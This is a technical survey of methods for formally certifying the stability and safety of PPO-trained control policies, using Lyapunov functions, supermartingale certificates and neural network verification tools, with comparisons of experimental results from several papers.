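The choice of V matters as much as the controller, because a candidate can fail even when the system is stable. On the same stable pendulum, the simpler function θ² + ω² fails because it rises from 1 to 1.09 in the first step from θ = 1 and ω = 0.

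### Finding and checking a neural Lyapunov function

Quadratic functions have elliptical level sets, while the true region of attraction of a nonlinear system can have almost any shape. Richards and colleagues therefore use a neural network φ and define V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the sum of its squared outputs. They build each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. V is then zero at the target and positive everywhere else for any weights, so they only have to check the third condition.

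For a finished controller, g is fixed and the search adjusts only V. A typical training loss averages max(0, V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)) over sampled states, where κ is the fraction by which V should fall. When the loss reaches zero, a checker looks for a state in the level set where V does not fall. If it finds one, the search adds that state and others near it to the training data and starts another round. The proof is complete when the checker proves that no such state exists.

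One way to check that V never rises is to use a grid of states. Richards and colleagues require the change in V to be below −Lτ at every grid point, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the change and τ measures the spacing of the points. V then cannot rise at any state between the points. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas, can also check this. So can bound propagation, which treats the controller, the plant and V as one large network. For ReLU networks, exact methods can check every case, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) runs such an enumeration in parallel.

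The dependency problem arises again here, because x appears in both V(g(x)) and V(x). In the pendulum example, a tool that bounded the two terms separately could succeed only on boxes where the smallest value of V is more than 81.5 per cent of the largest. Bounding the difference as a single expression allows larger boxes.

### Why the check is hardest near the target

The decrease in V per step shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target. With the pendulum's V, one step from θ = 0.1 and ω = 0 reduces V by about 0.011. From θ = 0.01 the reduction is 0.00011, and from θ = 0.001 it is about 0.000001. A bound that is too loose by 0.0001 can still prove that V decreases from the first state, and barely from the second, but not from the third.

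Splitting boxes can't extend the proof all the way to the target. If the boxes have to shrink in proportion to their distance from the target, each halving of that distance takes about as many new boxes as the last, so no finite number of them reaches it. A box that contains the target always fails, however small it is, because the fall in V is zero at the target and the condition is a strict inequality. The hand proof for the pendulum avoided this by bounding the error from sin θ by a multiple of V, so the error vanished at the target along with V.

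*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) assumes that the controller outputs zero action at the target and that the plant then stays there. A PPO controller that rests slightly off target breaks this assumption, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning policies often reach only a neighbourhood of the target.

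The usual way to avoid both difficulties is to require V to fall only outside a small ball around the target. This proves the weaker claim that the system ends up near the target for good, though it may keep moving or settle at a point other than the target. Let c be the largest value that V takes in the ball or one step after any state in it, and suppose that c is no larger than ρ. Since V falls everywhere else in the level set V ≤ ρ, the state must eventually enter the set V ≤ c. It can never leave that set, because the next value of V is at most c if the state is inside the ball and lower than the current value if it is outside.

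The final set is larger than the ball. With the pendulum's V, a ball of radius 0.05 gives c ≈ 0.017, and the set V ≤ c includes leans of up to 0.09 rad, about 5 degrees. Long and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for a cart and pole. The second ball is large for a system meant to come to rest at one point.

### The value function as a candidate

A Lyapunov function has to summarise a state's whole future in one number, and PPO already trains a network to do something similar. Let ℓ(x) be the cost of one step, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and let J(x) be the total discounted cost from x under the noise-free controller. Then

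J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(g(x))

With γ = 1 and a finite total, this gives J(g(x)) − J(x) = −ℓ(x). The total falls by the cost just paid, so if the cost is zero only at the target, J satisfies all three conditions. With γ below 1, the change becomes

J(g(x)) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x)]/γ

J now falls only where ℓ(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). At γ = 0.99, the current step's cost must exceed a hundredth of the total discounted cost. This condition fails in low-cost states that lead to high-cost ones, such as an upright pendulum that is about to tip over. A pendulum resting off target has the same cost ℓ at every step, so J = ℓ/(1 − γ) and J does not change.

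PPO's value network also only approximates the value of the noisy policy, so even with γ = 1 it would still need checking.

Discounting can make the controller itself unstable. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system taken from Postoyan and colleagues (2017):

x′ = 2x + u

Here x′ is the next state and each step costs x² + u². Without control, the state doubles at every step. The optimal discounted cost has the form J(x) = Px², where P is the positive solution of

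γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

The best action is u = −2γP/(1 + γP) · x, so the closed loop multiplies the state by 2/(1 + γP) at each step.

| Discount factor γ | P | Multiplier | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.84 | 1.08 | diverges |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | stays where it is |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 | converges |
| 0.99 | 4.23 | 0.39 | converges quickly |

The multiplier is below 1 exactly when γP > 1, or equivalently when γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.3, the optimal controller lets the state double about every nine steps. Setting u = −2x would bring the state to zero in one step at a total cost of 5x², but the total cost of letting it grow is only 2.84x². Each step's cost is 17 per cent higher than the previous step's, but its weight in the total is 70 per cent lower.

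PPO's usual γ of 0.99 is far above the threshold in this example, but the threshold depends on the plant, the cost and the control period. Finding the exact threshold requires solving for the optimal controller at each γ, which is much harder in larger systems. Postoyan and colleagues therefore derived a simpler test, which adds a quadratic term to J and gives a discount factor above which the sum is certain to be a Lyapunov function. In this example, the test guarantees stability only for γ above 0.809.

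The gap between 1/3 and 0.809 comes from the test, because x² is a Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3. The best choice here makes the added quadratic term negligible. The test then replaces J with the undiscounted optimal cost, 4.24x², and counts only the x² part of the step's cost. It also drops a factor of 1/γ, and dropping this factor alone raises the threshold from 0.764 to 0.809.

### Letting the function rise for a few steps

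Long and colleagues relax the third condition. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_M be the next M states after x. Instead of a fall at every step, they require

(1/M)[w₁V(x₁) + w₂V(x₂) + … + w_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

The weights w are nonnegative, average at least 1 and may depend on x. If V were at least V(x) at all M later states, the left side would also be at least V(x), so at least one of the M values must be lower. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of falling values at most M steps apart, which is enough to prove convergence for a Lipschitz controller.

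A function that fails as an ordinary Lyapunov function can still satisfy the condition. In the small-angle pendulum example, starting from θ = 1 and ω = 0, θ² + ω² rises from 1 to 1.77 after seven steps, then drops below 1 at the fourteenth. After 16 steps, it is below its initial value for every starting state except the origin. Putting all the weight on the sixteenth step therefore makes it a valid generalised Lyapunov function.

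For the system x′ = 2x + u, Long and colleagues report that a two-step test with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the guaranteed threshold for γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and that more steps bring it closer to 1/3. These figures may be unreliable, because the matrix inequalities printed in the paper can also be satisfied at γ = 0.1, where the state is multiplied by 1.73 at each step and diverges. The inequality for the second step probably has a sign error. The multi-step condition itself does not depend on this calculation.

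For trained policies, Long and colleagues combine the learned value function with a second network φ, called the residual network:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²

Subtracting the values at the target makes V(0) = 0, and the last term keeps V positive elsewhere. A third network chooses the weights w for each state. The policy and J stay fixed while the other two networks train on simulated runs, with a penalty wherever the weighted average exceeds 98 per cent of V(x). Training takes about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart and pole.

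They applied the method to policies from PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model. On Gymnasium's pendulum, with M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 random test states for all three policies. This task is hard for a Lyapunov function because the motor is weak, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top. On a cart-and-pole swing-up task from the DeepMind Control Suite, with M = 20, the condition held at all one million test states for SAC and TD-MPC. That result excludes PPO because its policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states.

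Although Long and colleagues describe these policies as certified, they checked them only on samples. With no failures in 10,000 independent draws, one can be 95 per cent confident that the condition fails on less than about 0.03 per cent of the pendulum's state space. The condition could still fail throughout a region measuring about 0.17 rad by 0.17 rad/s.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Graphs*, also rely on samples to certify PPO controllers. They trained up to 37 controllers, each for a different target in a two-dimensional system, and a Lyapunov network for each. To estimate a region of attraction, they tested 1,000 random states in a ring around the target and moved the ring outwards until a state failed. They call the results formal certificates, but the untested states could fail. Their regions are balls instead of level sets of the Lyapunov function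 V, so even checking every state in a ball would not show that trajectories stay there.

Long and colleagues do have formal proofs for another set of controllers, each trained jointly with a Lyapunov function instead of by PPO. They used the bound-propagation tool α,β-CROWN to verify the condition throughout the certified region. The table gives the region's size for different numbers of steps, in the units of each system's state.

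| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

Going from one step to three doubled the pendulum's region but enlarged the other two by only about 10 per cent. Verification took longer because the tool had to bound several future states at once. The weights were constants chosen by grid search because Long and colleagues found that verifying learned weights as well was too difficult for current tools. The controllers had only eight neurons per layer. The proofs apply to Euler steps of 0.05 s and do not cover the motion between steps.

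Unlike an ordinary certificate, a multi-step certificate doesn't guarantee that the state stays inside the certified region. V may rise for a while, so a trajectory can leave the region before returning to it. The proof still guarantees convergence, but a designer who needs the state to stay inside the region has to prove that separately.

### Certificates for a spacecraft

A docking spacecraft has to reach a region around its target without breaking the speed limit, and it does not have to settle at an exact point. This suits a different kind of certificate, which *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* calls a reach-while-avoid certificate. The function V has to satisfy three conditions:

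- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal with V at most 1, the next value is lower by at least 10⁻⁷.

A trajectory that starts with V at most 1 can never reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. It also cannot stay outside the goal forever, because V has a lower limit and falls by at least a fixed amount at each step. V need not be zero anywhere or fall inside the goal, which avoids the difficulty near an exact target. The guarantee on timing is very weak. The third condition alone would allow ten million steps for V to fall by 1, whereas the PPO controllers of reasonable size docked in about 50 steps on average in simulation.

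The project started from a PPO controller with two layers of 20 ReLU neurons. It then retrained the controller jointly with a certificate network, using counterexamples from Marabou, an exact verifier for ReLU networks. The formal proofs apply to the retrained controllers, not PPO's original output, and cover the spacecraft only at its decision times.

Even for these small networks, the basic method produced a verified certificate in only one of 25 runs, each limited to 12 hours. Fixing the values of V in the goal and unsafe regions in advance made training easier and worked for starting positions up to 3 m from the target along each axis. Chaining controllers together extended this range. Each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous certificate covers, where the previous controller takes over. Five controllers covered starting positions up to 11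 m away after 5.7 hours of computation, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. The competition's docking problem starts much further out but does not require the spacecraft to arrive.

A companion project by Mandal and colleagues proved a multi-step condition for a controller that came directly from PPO, with a smaller network and a training set-up designed for verification. From any state, either the distance to the target or the speed had to fall by a fixed amount after some number of steps k. Both were measured as sums of absolute values along the two axes. They used Marabou to prove this for positions within 25 m along each axis and velocities within 0.2 m/s, with k no larger than 12.

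This condition implies that a spacecraft that stays within those bounds eventually moves closer to its target, but not that it arrives, since it could then drift away again. Mandal and colleagues left the second half of the proof to future work. Their hardest cases were again near the goal. The median region took 1.8 seconds to verify and the slowest took 72 minutes. For the original network with 256 neurons per layer, Marabou found counterexamples in many regions for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started within a metre of the target and moved steadily away before turning round.

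### Certificates proposed by a language model

A candidate V can also be found without training a network. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes V as an explicit formula, along with a formula for the controller if the system needs one. The software turns each condition on V into a separate statement to prove, and first tests these statements on sampled states. SMT solvers then try to prove those suited to them, with a limit of 30 seconds each. The rest go to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, where a language model writes a proof and corrects it using Lean's error messages. If a condition fails or remains unproved, the model proposes a new candidate. Only a solver or Lean can accept a proof, so the language model's mistakes can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate.

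Cao and colleagues tested this on 105 stability and safety problems and verified 81. They verified 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Solvers were enough for all 41 of the verified systems described by polynomials. Given the same certificates for the other 40, the solvers could prove only 18, because those systems include functions such as sines and cosines.

Lean can also prove the exact conditions right up to the target. Many earlier methods exclude a neighbourhood of the target or accept a δ-sat answer, which settles only a slightly loosened version of the question. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on the 51 systems that at least one of them could handle. These methods verified 19 systems under their own criteria, but only 11 of those certificates passed a recheck under the exact conditions. *LLM2Cert* verified 40 systems under the exact conditions.

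A finished PPO controller would be harder to prove stable. In *LLM2Cert*, the language model chooses the controller and the certificate together, and the controllers are formulas such as u = −x/(1 + x²), which a proof can handle with a few lines of algebra. A PPO controller is already fixed and typically has thousands of weights, so the proof would have to deal with the whole network.

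## Does more PPO training make a controller easier to certify?

More PPO training makes a controller easier to certify, up to a point. In the most direct experiment, controllers with brief PPO training almost never received a certificate, while those with two and a half times as much training always did. The benefit seems to fade once the controller works, and much longer training may make certification slightly slower. The experiments behind these findings all add random disturbances to the plant, so the certificates must allow for noise.

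### A certificate for a noisy plant

On a pendulum that receives small random pushes, even a good controller cannot make a Lyapunov function fall at every step or bring the state to rest at one exact point. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, therefore use a ranking supermartingale, a tool that computer scientists developed to prove that programs with random choices eventually stop. Let f(x, a, ξ) be the plant's next state when the current state is x, the action is a and the random disturbance is ξ. A continuous function V that is never negative is a ranking supermartingale for a target set S if, for some fixed η > 0,

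E[V(f(x, π(x), ξ))] ≤ V(x) − η

at every state x outside S. Here E averages over the disturbance, so V may rise after an unlucky push as long as it falls on average.

Each step outside S lowers the expected value of V by at least η, and V cannot go below zero. The expected number of steps before the system reaches S is therefore at most V(x)/η, so the system reaches S with probability 1. For example, suppose the next state is 0.8x + ξ, where ξ is symmetric and at most 0.02 in magnitude, and S contains all states between −0.2 and 0.2. With V = |x|, the expected fall outside S is 0.2|x|, which is at least 0.04. From x = 1, the expected time to reach S is at most 25 steps. Without noise, it would take 8 steps. The bound is loose because V falls by more than 0.04 per step at first.

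This certificate avoids two difficulties of the Lyapunov conditions. The required decrease does not shrink to zero near the target, because the certificate's value need not decrease inside S. The certificate also allows a PPO controller to settle slightly off target, provided that the resting point lies in S.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the system stays in S after reaching it, assuming that no disturbance can push it out. Their algorithm doesn't check this assumption. It checks only that V falls. If the assumption is wrong, the certificate still shows that the system returns to S after leaving it, as long as it remains in the region that the proof covers.

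### What the grid check costs

To prove the inequality at infinitely many states, Lechner and colleagues check a stricter version on a grid, as Richards and colleagues did for Lyapunov functions. At each grid point, the tool bounds the expected value of the neural network V. It divides the possible disturbances into small cells, bounds V over each cell with interval arithmetic and weights the results by probability. Averaging V over random samples would give only a statistical estimate.

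Every state is within a distance τ, called the mesh, of some grid point. The distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants for the certificate, the plant and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the action by at most L_π τ. Since both the state and the action have changed, the next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V times that. V at the current state also changes, by at most L_V τ. The total is τK, where

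K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)

If the expected fall in V exceeds τK at every grid point, V therefore falls on average at every state in between.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 4, so that K = 12, and that V falls by 0.06 at every grid point. The mesh can then be at most about 0.005. In two dimensions, this allows square cells 0.005 wide, so a region 1.4 wide in each direction needs 280 × 280 points, or about 78,000. In four dimensions, the same total distance is split among four coordinates instead of two, so the cells can be only 0.0025 wide and the grid needs 560⁴ points, or about 10¹¹.

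Certifying a controller takes fewer grid points if its Lipschitz constant, L_π, is smaller. If L_π is 2 instead of 4, K falls to 8 and the two-dimensional grid shrinks to about 35,000 points. The four-dimensional grid shrinks by a factor of five, to about 20 billion points.

The size of the grid also depends on how strongly the plant responds to the controller's actions. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) calculates that, for a noisy pendulum, one unit of action can change the next state by up to 8.4. Using 8.4 for L_f in the illustration, with L_π = 4, raises K to 86 and the two-dimensional grid to about 4 million points.

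The method can still certify a PPO-trained network without changing it. Lechner and colleagues trained a controller with two layers of 128 ReLU neurons for a noisy pendulum, using PPO with a penalty that kept the network's Lipschitz constant low. They then found and verified a ranking supermartingale for this controller in 176 seconds. The proof covers states where the absolute values of the angle and angular velocity sum to at most 0.5, and the target set contains those where they sum to at most 0.2.

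### Certificates after 20 to 50 iterations

In *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) varied the amount of PPO training before searching for a certificate. Their plant has two state variables and is linear, apart from a limit on the action and small random disturbances. The reward was 1 for each step inside the target set and 0 otherwise.

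Each PPO iteration collected 30 runs and went through the data ten times, or 30 times in the first iteration. The discount factor was 0.99 and the clipping parameter 0.2. The policy and the certificate each had two layers of 128 ReLU neurons. As in the earlier work, a penalty discouraged large Lipschitz constants during PPO, with a threshold of 3 for the policy.

After this pre-training, they searched for a certificate in two ways. One froze the policy and trained only V. The other also adjusted the policy whenever the grid check found violations. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, each with a different random seed.

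| PPO iterations | Policy frozen | Policy trainable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

No run succeeded without PPO training either, but the paper prints that result as "0/0", so the number of attempts is unclear.

The jump in successes between 20 and 30 iterations is unlikely to be luck. With frozen policies, all six successes of these two groups came at 30 iterations, which would happen by chance only about once in 185 times if both amounts of training were equally good. Ten seeds are too few to distinguish 40 iterations from 50. Making the policy trainable added only three successes in 40 runs, so most of the improvement came from PPO.

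Policies trained for more iterations also finished training with less exploration noise. The standard deviation of PPO's noise fell linearly from 0.5 in the first iteration to 0.05 in the fiftieth, and was still about 0.33 after 20 iterations and 0.23 after 30. The longer-trained policies had therefore trained under conditions closer to those of the noise-free controller. The Lipschitz penalty was also applied for longer, which may have made these policies gentler and the grid check easier. These effects cannot be separated from the benefit of more experience using the table alone.

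The longest training was also short by usual standards, at 50 iterations or 1,500 runs. The results therefore cover a controller's improvement from poor to adequate on an easy plant, but not the effect of continuing to train it long after it works.

### Why under-trained policies get stuck

In one of the failed runs after 20 iterations, the trained V met the condition everywhere except at one state near the bottom left of the region. A single such state invalidates the certificate, but it barely affects the training loss, which averages the violations over all grid points. On the 78,000-point grid in the illustration, a violation of 0.06 at one point would add less than a millionth to the loss.

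Further training rarely helps when a policy drives the system to a resting place outside the target set. V can decrease until the system stops there, but not afterwards. To fix this, the policy has to steer towards the target set from most of the region, and V has to decrease in that direction. Small changes towards that solution break the decrease condition at many states that currently satisfy it, so the loss has to rise before it can fall. Žikelić and colleagues describe this as a local minimum and consider gradient descent unlikely to escape it.

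If such a policy is frozen, there is no certificate for the search to find. The first column of the table therefore partly measures how many policies were stable at all. Žikelić and colleagues do not report how many of the uncertified policies worked in simulation. Their experiment thus gives good evidence that a policy needs enough training to be stable, but little evidence on whether extra training makes a stable policy easier to certify.

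In theory, more PPO training might make a controller easier to certify by teaching it to reach the target set sooner. Suppose that, without noise, a controller reaches the set in n steps and stays there. With a reward of 1 inside the set and 0 outside, its discounted reward is v = γⁿ/(1 − γ), because the first n rewards are zero. Let V = 1/(1 − γ) − v, which is never negative. One step towards the target lowers V by γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, this fall is 0.37 for a start 100 steps away but only 0.007 for a start 500 steps away, so a controller that arrives sooner leaves more room for error in the proof.

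In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for noisy systems. If the expected time to reach the target set is at most n, V falls on average by at least (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹. This bound is lower because it allows for systems that leave the set again. They tested the result on finite systems, where the value function can be calculated exactly. In a system with continuous states, even the exact function may not suit a grid check. Without noise, for example, V jumps wherever n changes by one, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

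### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

A ranking supermartingale does not rule out dangerous states on the way to the target. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the system avoid them. Its certificate, a probabilistic version of the reach-while-avoid certificate for the docking spacecraft, proves that the system reaches the target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. V is never negative and, as for the spacecraft, is at most 1 at every starting state. But V must now be at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. It also has to fall only on average, by at least a fixed amount, from every state outside the target set where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

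For p = 0.9, V would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before the system could enter an unsafe state. The probability of this is at most 10 per cent, because a higher probability would make the average value of V greater than 1, which is impossible if V starts at 1 or less and falls on average.

The experiments tested the method on a linear system, a noisy inverted pendulum and a task where an agent has to avoid two obstacles. The pendulum starts with its angle and angular velocity within ±0.3, and the controller has to bring both within ±0.2. The unsafe states are those where the pendulum leans between 0.6 and 0.7 rad to one side and is not moving back towards upright.

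The main experiment began with policies trained for 100 PPO iterations, and a second one tried to repair policies trained for only 20. The table shows the highest probability that the method proved within three hours. For the older certificate, the search used a ranking supermartingale and then calculated a safety probability from it.

| Task | 100 iterations, older certificate | 100 iterations, new certificate | 20 iterations, policy frozen | 20 iterations, policy trainable |
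|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

These percentages are proven lower limits, so the true success rates may be higher. The limits also depend on the certificate used. For the pendulum after 100 iterations of pre-training, the proven probability was almost twice as high with the new certificate as with the older one.

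The pendulum result matches the earlier experiment, since joint training could not repair the policy left by 20 iterations of PPO. For the linear system, however, the guarantee was slightly higher after 20 iterations than after 100 when the search could adjust the policy. With only one figure for each case, the difference of 3.4 percentage points may be chance, but it does not support the idea that more PPO training always leads to a stronger guarantee. The search could also adjust the policies in the 100-iteration columns, so the certified policies there may differ from PPO's output.

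### Longer training with other algorithms

Guarantees close to 100 per cent are hard to prove with this certificate because they require a very steep V. On the pendulum, the unsafe states are only 0.3 away from the nearest starting state. For p = 0.9, V has to climb by at least 9 over that distance, so L_V must be at least 30. For p = 0.999999, L_V must be more than 3 million. Badings and colleagues solve this by training the logarithm of the certificate, which has to climb by only 13.8 for the same p, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 46. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks and refine the grid only where the check fails.

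With these changes, they proved a probability of 99.9999 per cent on four two-dimensional tasks, starting from policies that PPO had trained for 100,000 steps with a Lipschitz penalty. The proof for the pendulum took 137 seconds on average. Without the logarithm and the tighter constants, their software took 721 seconds to prove 80 per cent for the pendulum and could not reliably prove 90 per cent within half an hour. Better verification made a large difference with no extra PPO training, but tasks with more dimensions remained difficult. On a task with four state variables, the improved method proved 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes for only five of ten seeds.

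Badings and colleagues then compared policies from four other algorithms after 10,000, 100,000 and a million training steps, without a Lipschitz penalty. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, limits the KL divergence of each update. A2C is a simpler policy-gradient method, and TQC is a relative of SAC. The table gives the average time in seconds to certify the pendulum at 99.9999 per cent. The two settings differ in the weight that the certificate's training gives to the required fall in V and in the size of the safety margin it adds. "Failed" means at least three of ten runs took more than 30 minutes.

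| Setting | Training steps | TRPO | TQC | SAC | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 219 | 206 | failed | 196 |
| A | 100,000 | failed | 279 | 295 | 193 |
| A | 1,000,000 | 267 | failed | failed | failed |
| B | 10,000 | 365 | 652 | 543 | 415 |
| B | 100,000 | 427 | 708 | 400 | 447 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 525 | 498 | 334 | 496 |

Under setting A, three of the four algorithms failed after a million steps, compared with one after 10,000. Under setting B, every combination succeeded, and the SAC policies became faster to certify as training continued. The setting therefore mattered at least as much as the length of training. Certification times varied between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 312 seconds.

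Across all four tasks, Badings and colleagues conclude that longer training tends to increase certification time slightly, and suggest that the policies may be over-trained for reward. For TRPO, the closest relative of PPO in the comparison, average certification time rose by 10 to 55 per cent between 10,000 and a million training steps on the pendulum and the two linear tasks. PPO was not part of the comparison, and its separate results are not comparable because those policies were trained with a Lipschitz penalty and, on most tasks, a different reward.

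These times measure how much work it took to turn each policy into one that the method could certify, not how hard the original policy was to certify, because the search adjusted each policy along with its certificate. The times may have increased because, without a penalty, longer training makes the policy steeper as it learns to use stronger torques closer to the target. A larger L_π would require a finer grid or more changes to the policy. Badings and colleagues do not report how the Lipschitz constants of the original policies changed during training, so this explanation remains untested.

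## Which features of the network and the control loop matter?

Besides deciding how long to run PPO, a designer chooses the network's size, its activation function, how often it acts and how to keep its output within the motor's limits. Each choice can affect how long a proof takes or whether it succeeds. Few experiments vary only one of these choices, and most use networks that imitate another controller or whose training algorithm the researchers don't name. The results are therefore better evidence about verification tools than about PPO.

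### Network size

In mixed-integer programming, each ReLU neuron can add one yes-or-no variable. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum a lies between −1 and 3, its output is z, and β is either 0 or 1. Four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ a

z ≤ 3β

z ≤ a + (1 − β)

If β = 1, the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ a, so z = a and the neuron is on. If β = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0 and the neuron is off. The solver first lets β take any value between 0 and 1, which gives z ≤ 3(a + 1)/4, the same upper line as in CROWN. If that bound is too loose, the solver tries β = 0 and β = 1 separately. Each additional neuron split this way can double the number of cases.

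In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) trained ReLU networks to imitate a model predictive controller for a power converter with two state variables, then computed the largest difference between each network and the original controller. The solving time grew exponentially with both the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer.

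This experiment nearly isolates the effect of network size, because the plant, the original controller and the solver stayed the same. But each network had its own trained weights, which also affect solving time. Only unstable neurons, whose range includes zero, need a binary variable. The experiment needed only one copy of the network. A single formula covering 20 control steps needs 20 copies, so a network with two layers of 64 neurons could need up to 2,560 binary variables.

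Schwan and colleagues recommend deep networks over wide ones, arguing that extra layers increase the range of functions a network can represent faster than extra neurons per layer do. They did not compare a deep and a shallow controller that perform equally well. The advice may be wrong for tools that compute bounds layer by layer, since every extra layer starts from bounds that are already loose. In *POLAR* (2021), the predecessor of POLAR-Express, the computation needed to track errors through the network grows with the square of the number of layers.

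Making a network smaller does not always make a proof easier, because a small network may control the plant badly. In the docking experiment with seven network sizes, only the smallest network docked in fewer than 99 per cent of its runs. On another simple plant, Schwan and colleagues could prove stability for some very small networks but not for those with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. They attribute these failures to randomness in training.

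### Activation function

ReLU suits exact methods because its graph consists of two straight pieces. A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent tanh exactly, so a tool has to enclose it between bounds. In the worst case, though, approximately verifying a network with smooth activations is no harder than exactly verifying a ReLU network. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), reachability analysis with an error tolerance is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation function, just as exact verification is for ReLU networks.

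The TORA benchmark in the 2026 competition seems to offer a practical comparison, because it has one ReLU network and two smooth ones, labelled sigmoid and tanh. In TORA, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by rotating a weight inside the cart.

| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 66 s, 240 boxes | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |
| CORA | 9.0 s | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s, 12 boxes | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |

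JuliaReach took about 500 times as long on the ReLU network as on the other two, while CROWN-Reach took about half as long on it as on the others. But the networks have different tasks. The ReLU controller has to keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, making 20 decisions at one per second. The other two have to reach a goal region within 5 seconds, making 10 decisions at one every half second. The ReLU problem's set of starting states also has about 400 times the volume.

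These differences account for nearly all of JuliaReach's extra time. Each of its 240 boxes is only slightly larger than the whole starting set of the other two problems. JuliaReach took about 0.014 s per box per decision for the ReLU network, 0.015 s for the sigmoid network and 0.012 s for the tanh network. The activation function may still have affected how many boxes JuliaReach needed, because its team split the starting set to control the approximation error for the ReLU network.

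It is uncertain which activation functions one of the two smooth networks uses. Sasaki and colleagues write that both have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but elsewhere they call one of them "ReLU/tanh". Run time also depends on the software. JuliaReach took 232 s on the ReLU problem in 2025, before its developers reworked the code.

*POLAR* offers a cleaner comparison because it tested networks with the same layer sizes on the same plants. The table gives POLAR's running times in seconds. The last column is for networks that combine ReLU with tanh or, on benchmark 3, with sigmoid.

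| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 13 | 23 | 25 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 13 | 37 | 38 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 × 20 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 × 100 | 5 | 25 | 31 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 19 | 30 | 32 | 20 |

The ReLU networks were fastest or tied for fastest every time, usually by a factor of between 1.5 and 6. The networks also differ in their weights, so part of the gap could come from some controllers being steeper than others, but with six results in the same direction, that probably does not explain all of it. The table also suggests that size matters less for this kind of tool than for mixed-integer programming. Benchmark 5 has by far the largest networks, with 300 hidden neurons, yet its ReLU network took less time than three of the smaller ones. The plants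 differ, so these rows do not isolate the effect of size.

A Taylor expansion cannot represent ReLU's kink at zero, so POLAR can use a Bernstein polynomial instead, which is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. This polynomial never lies below a function that bends upwards, such as ReLU. For ReLU, the gap is largest at zero, so evaluating the polynomial there gives the maximum error exactly. If the neuron's weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1, this error is 0.5 for a straight line, 0.25 for a polynomial of degree 2 and 0.19 for degree 4. Designers can also use Bernstein polynomials as the network's activation functions.

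The advantage of ReLU depends on the tool. In the same tests, ReachNN\*, a later version of the tool from *ReachNN* (2019), took 117 s on the ReLU network in benchmark 5 but 41 s on the sigmoid one. The original method requires only that a network be Lipschitz continuous, which lets it handle every activation function but makes its error estimates very conservative.

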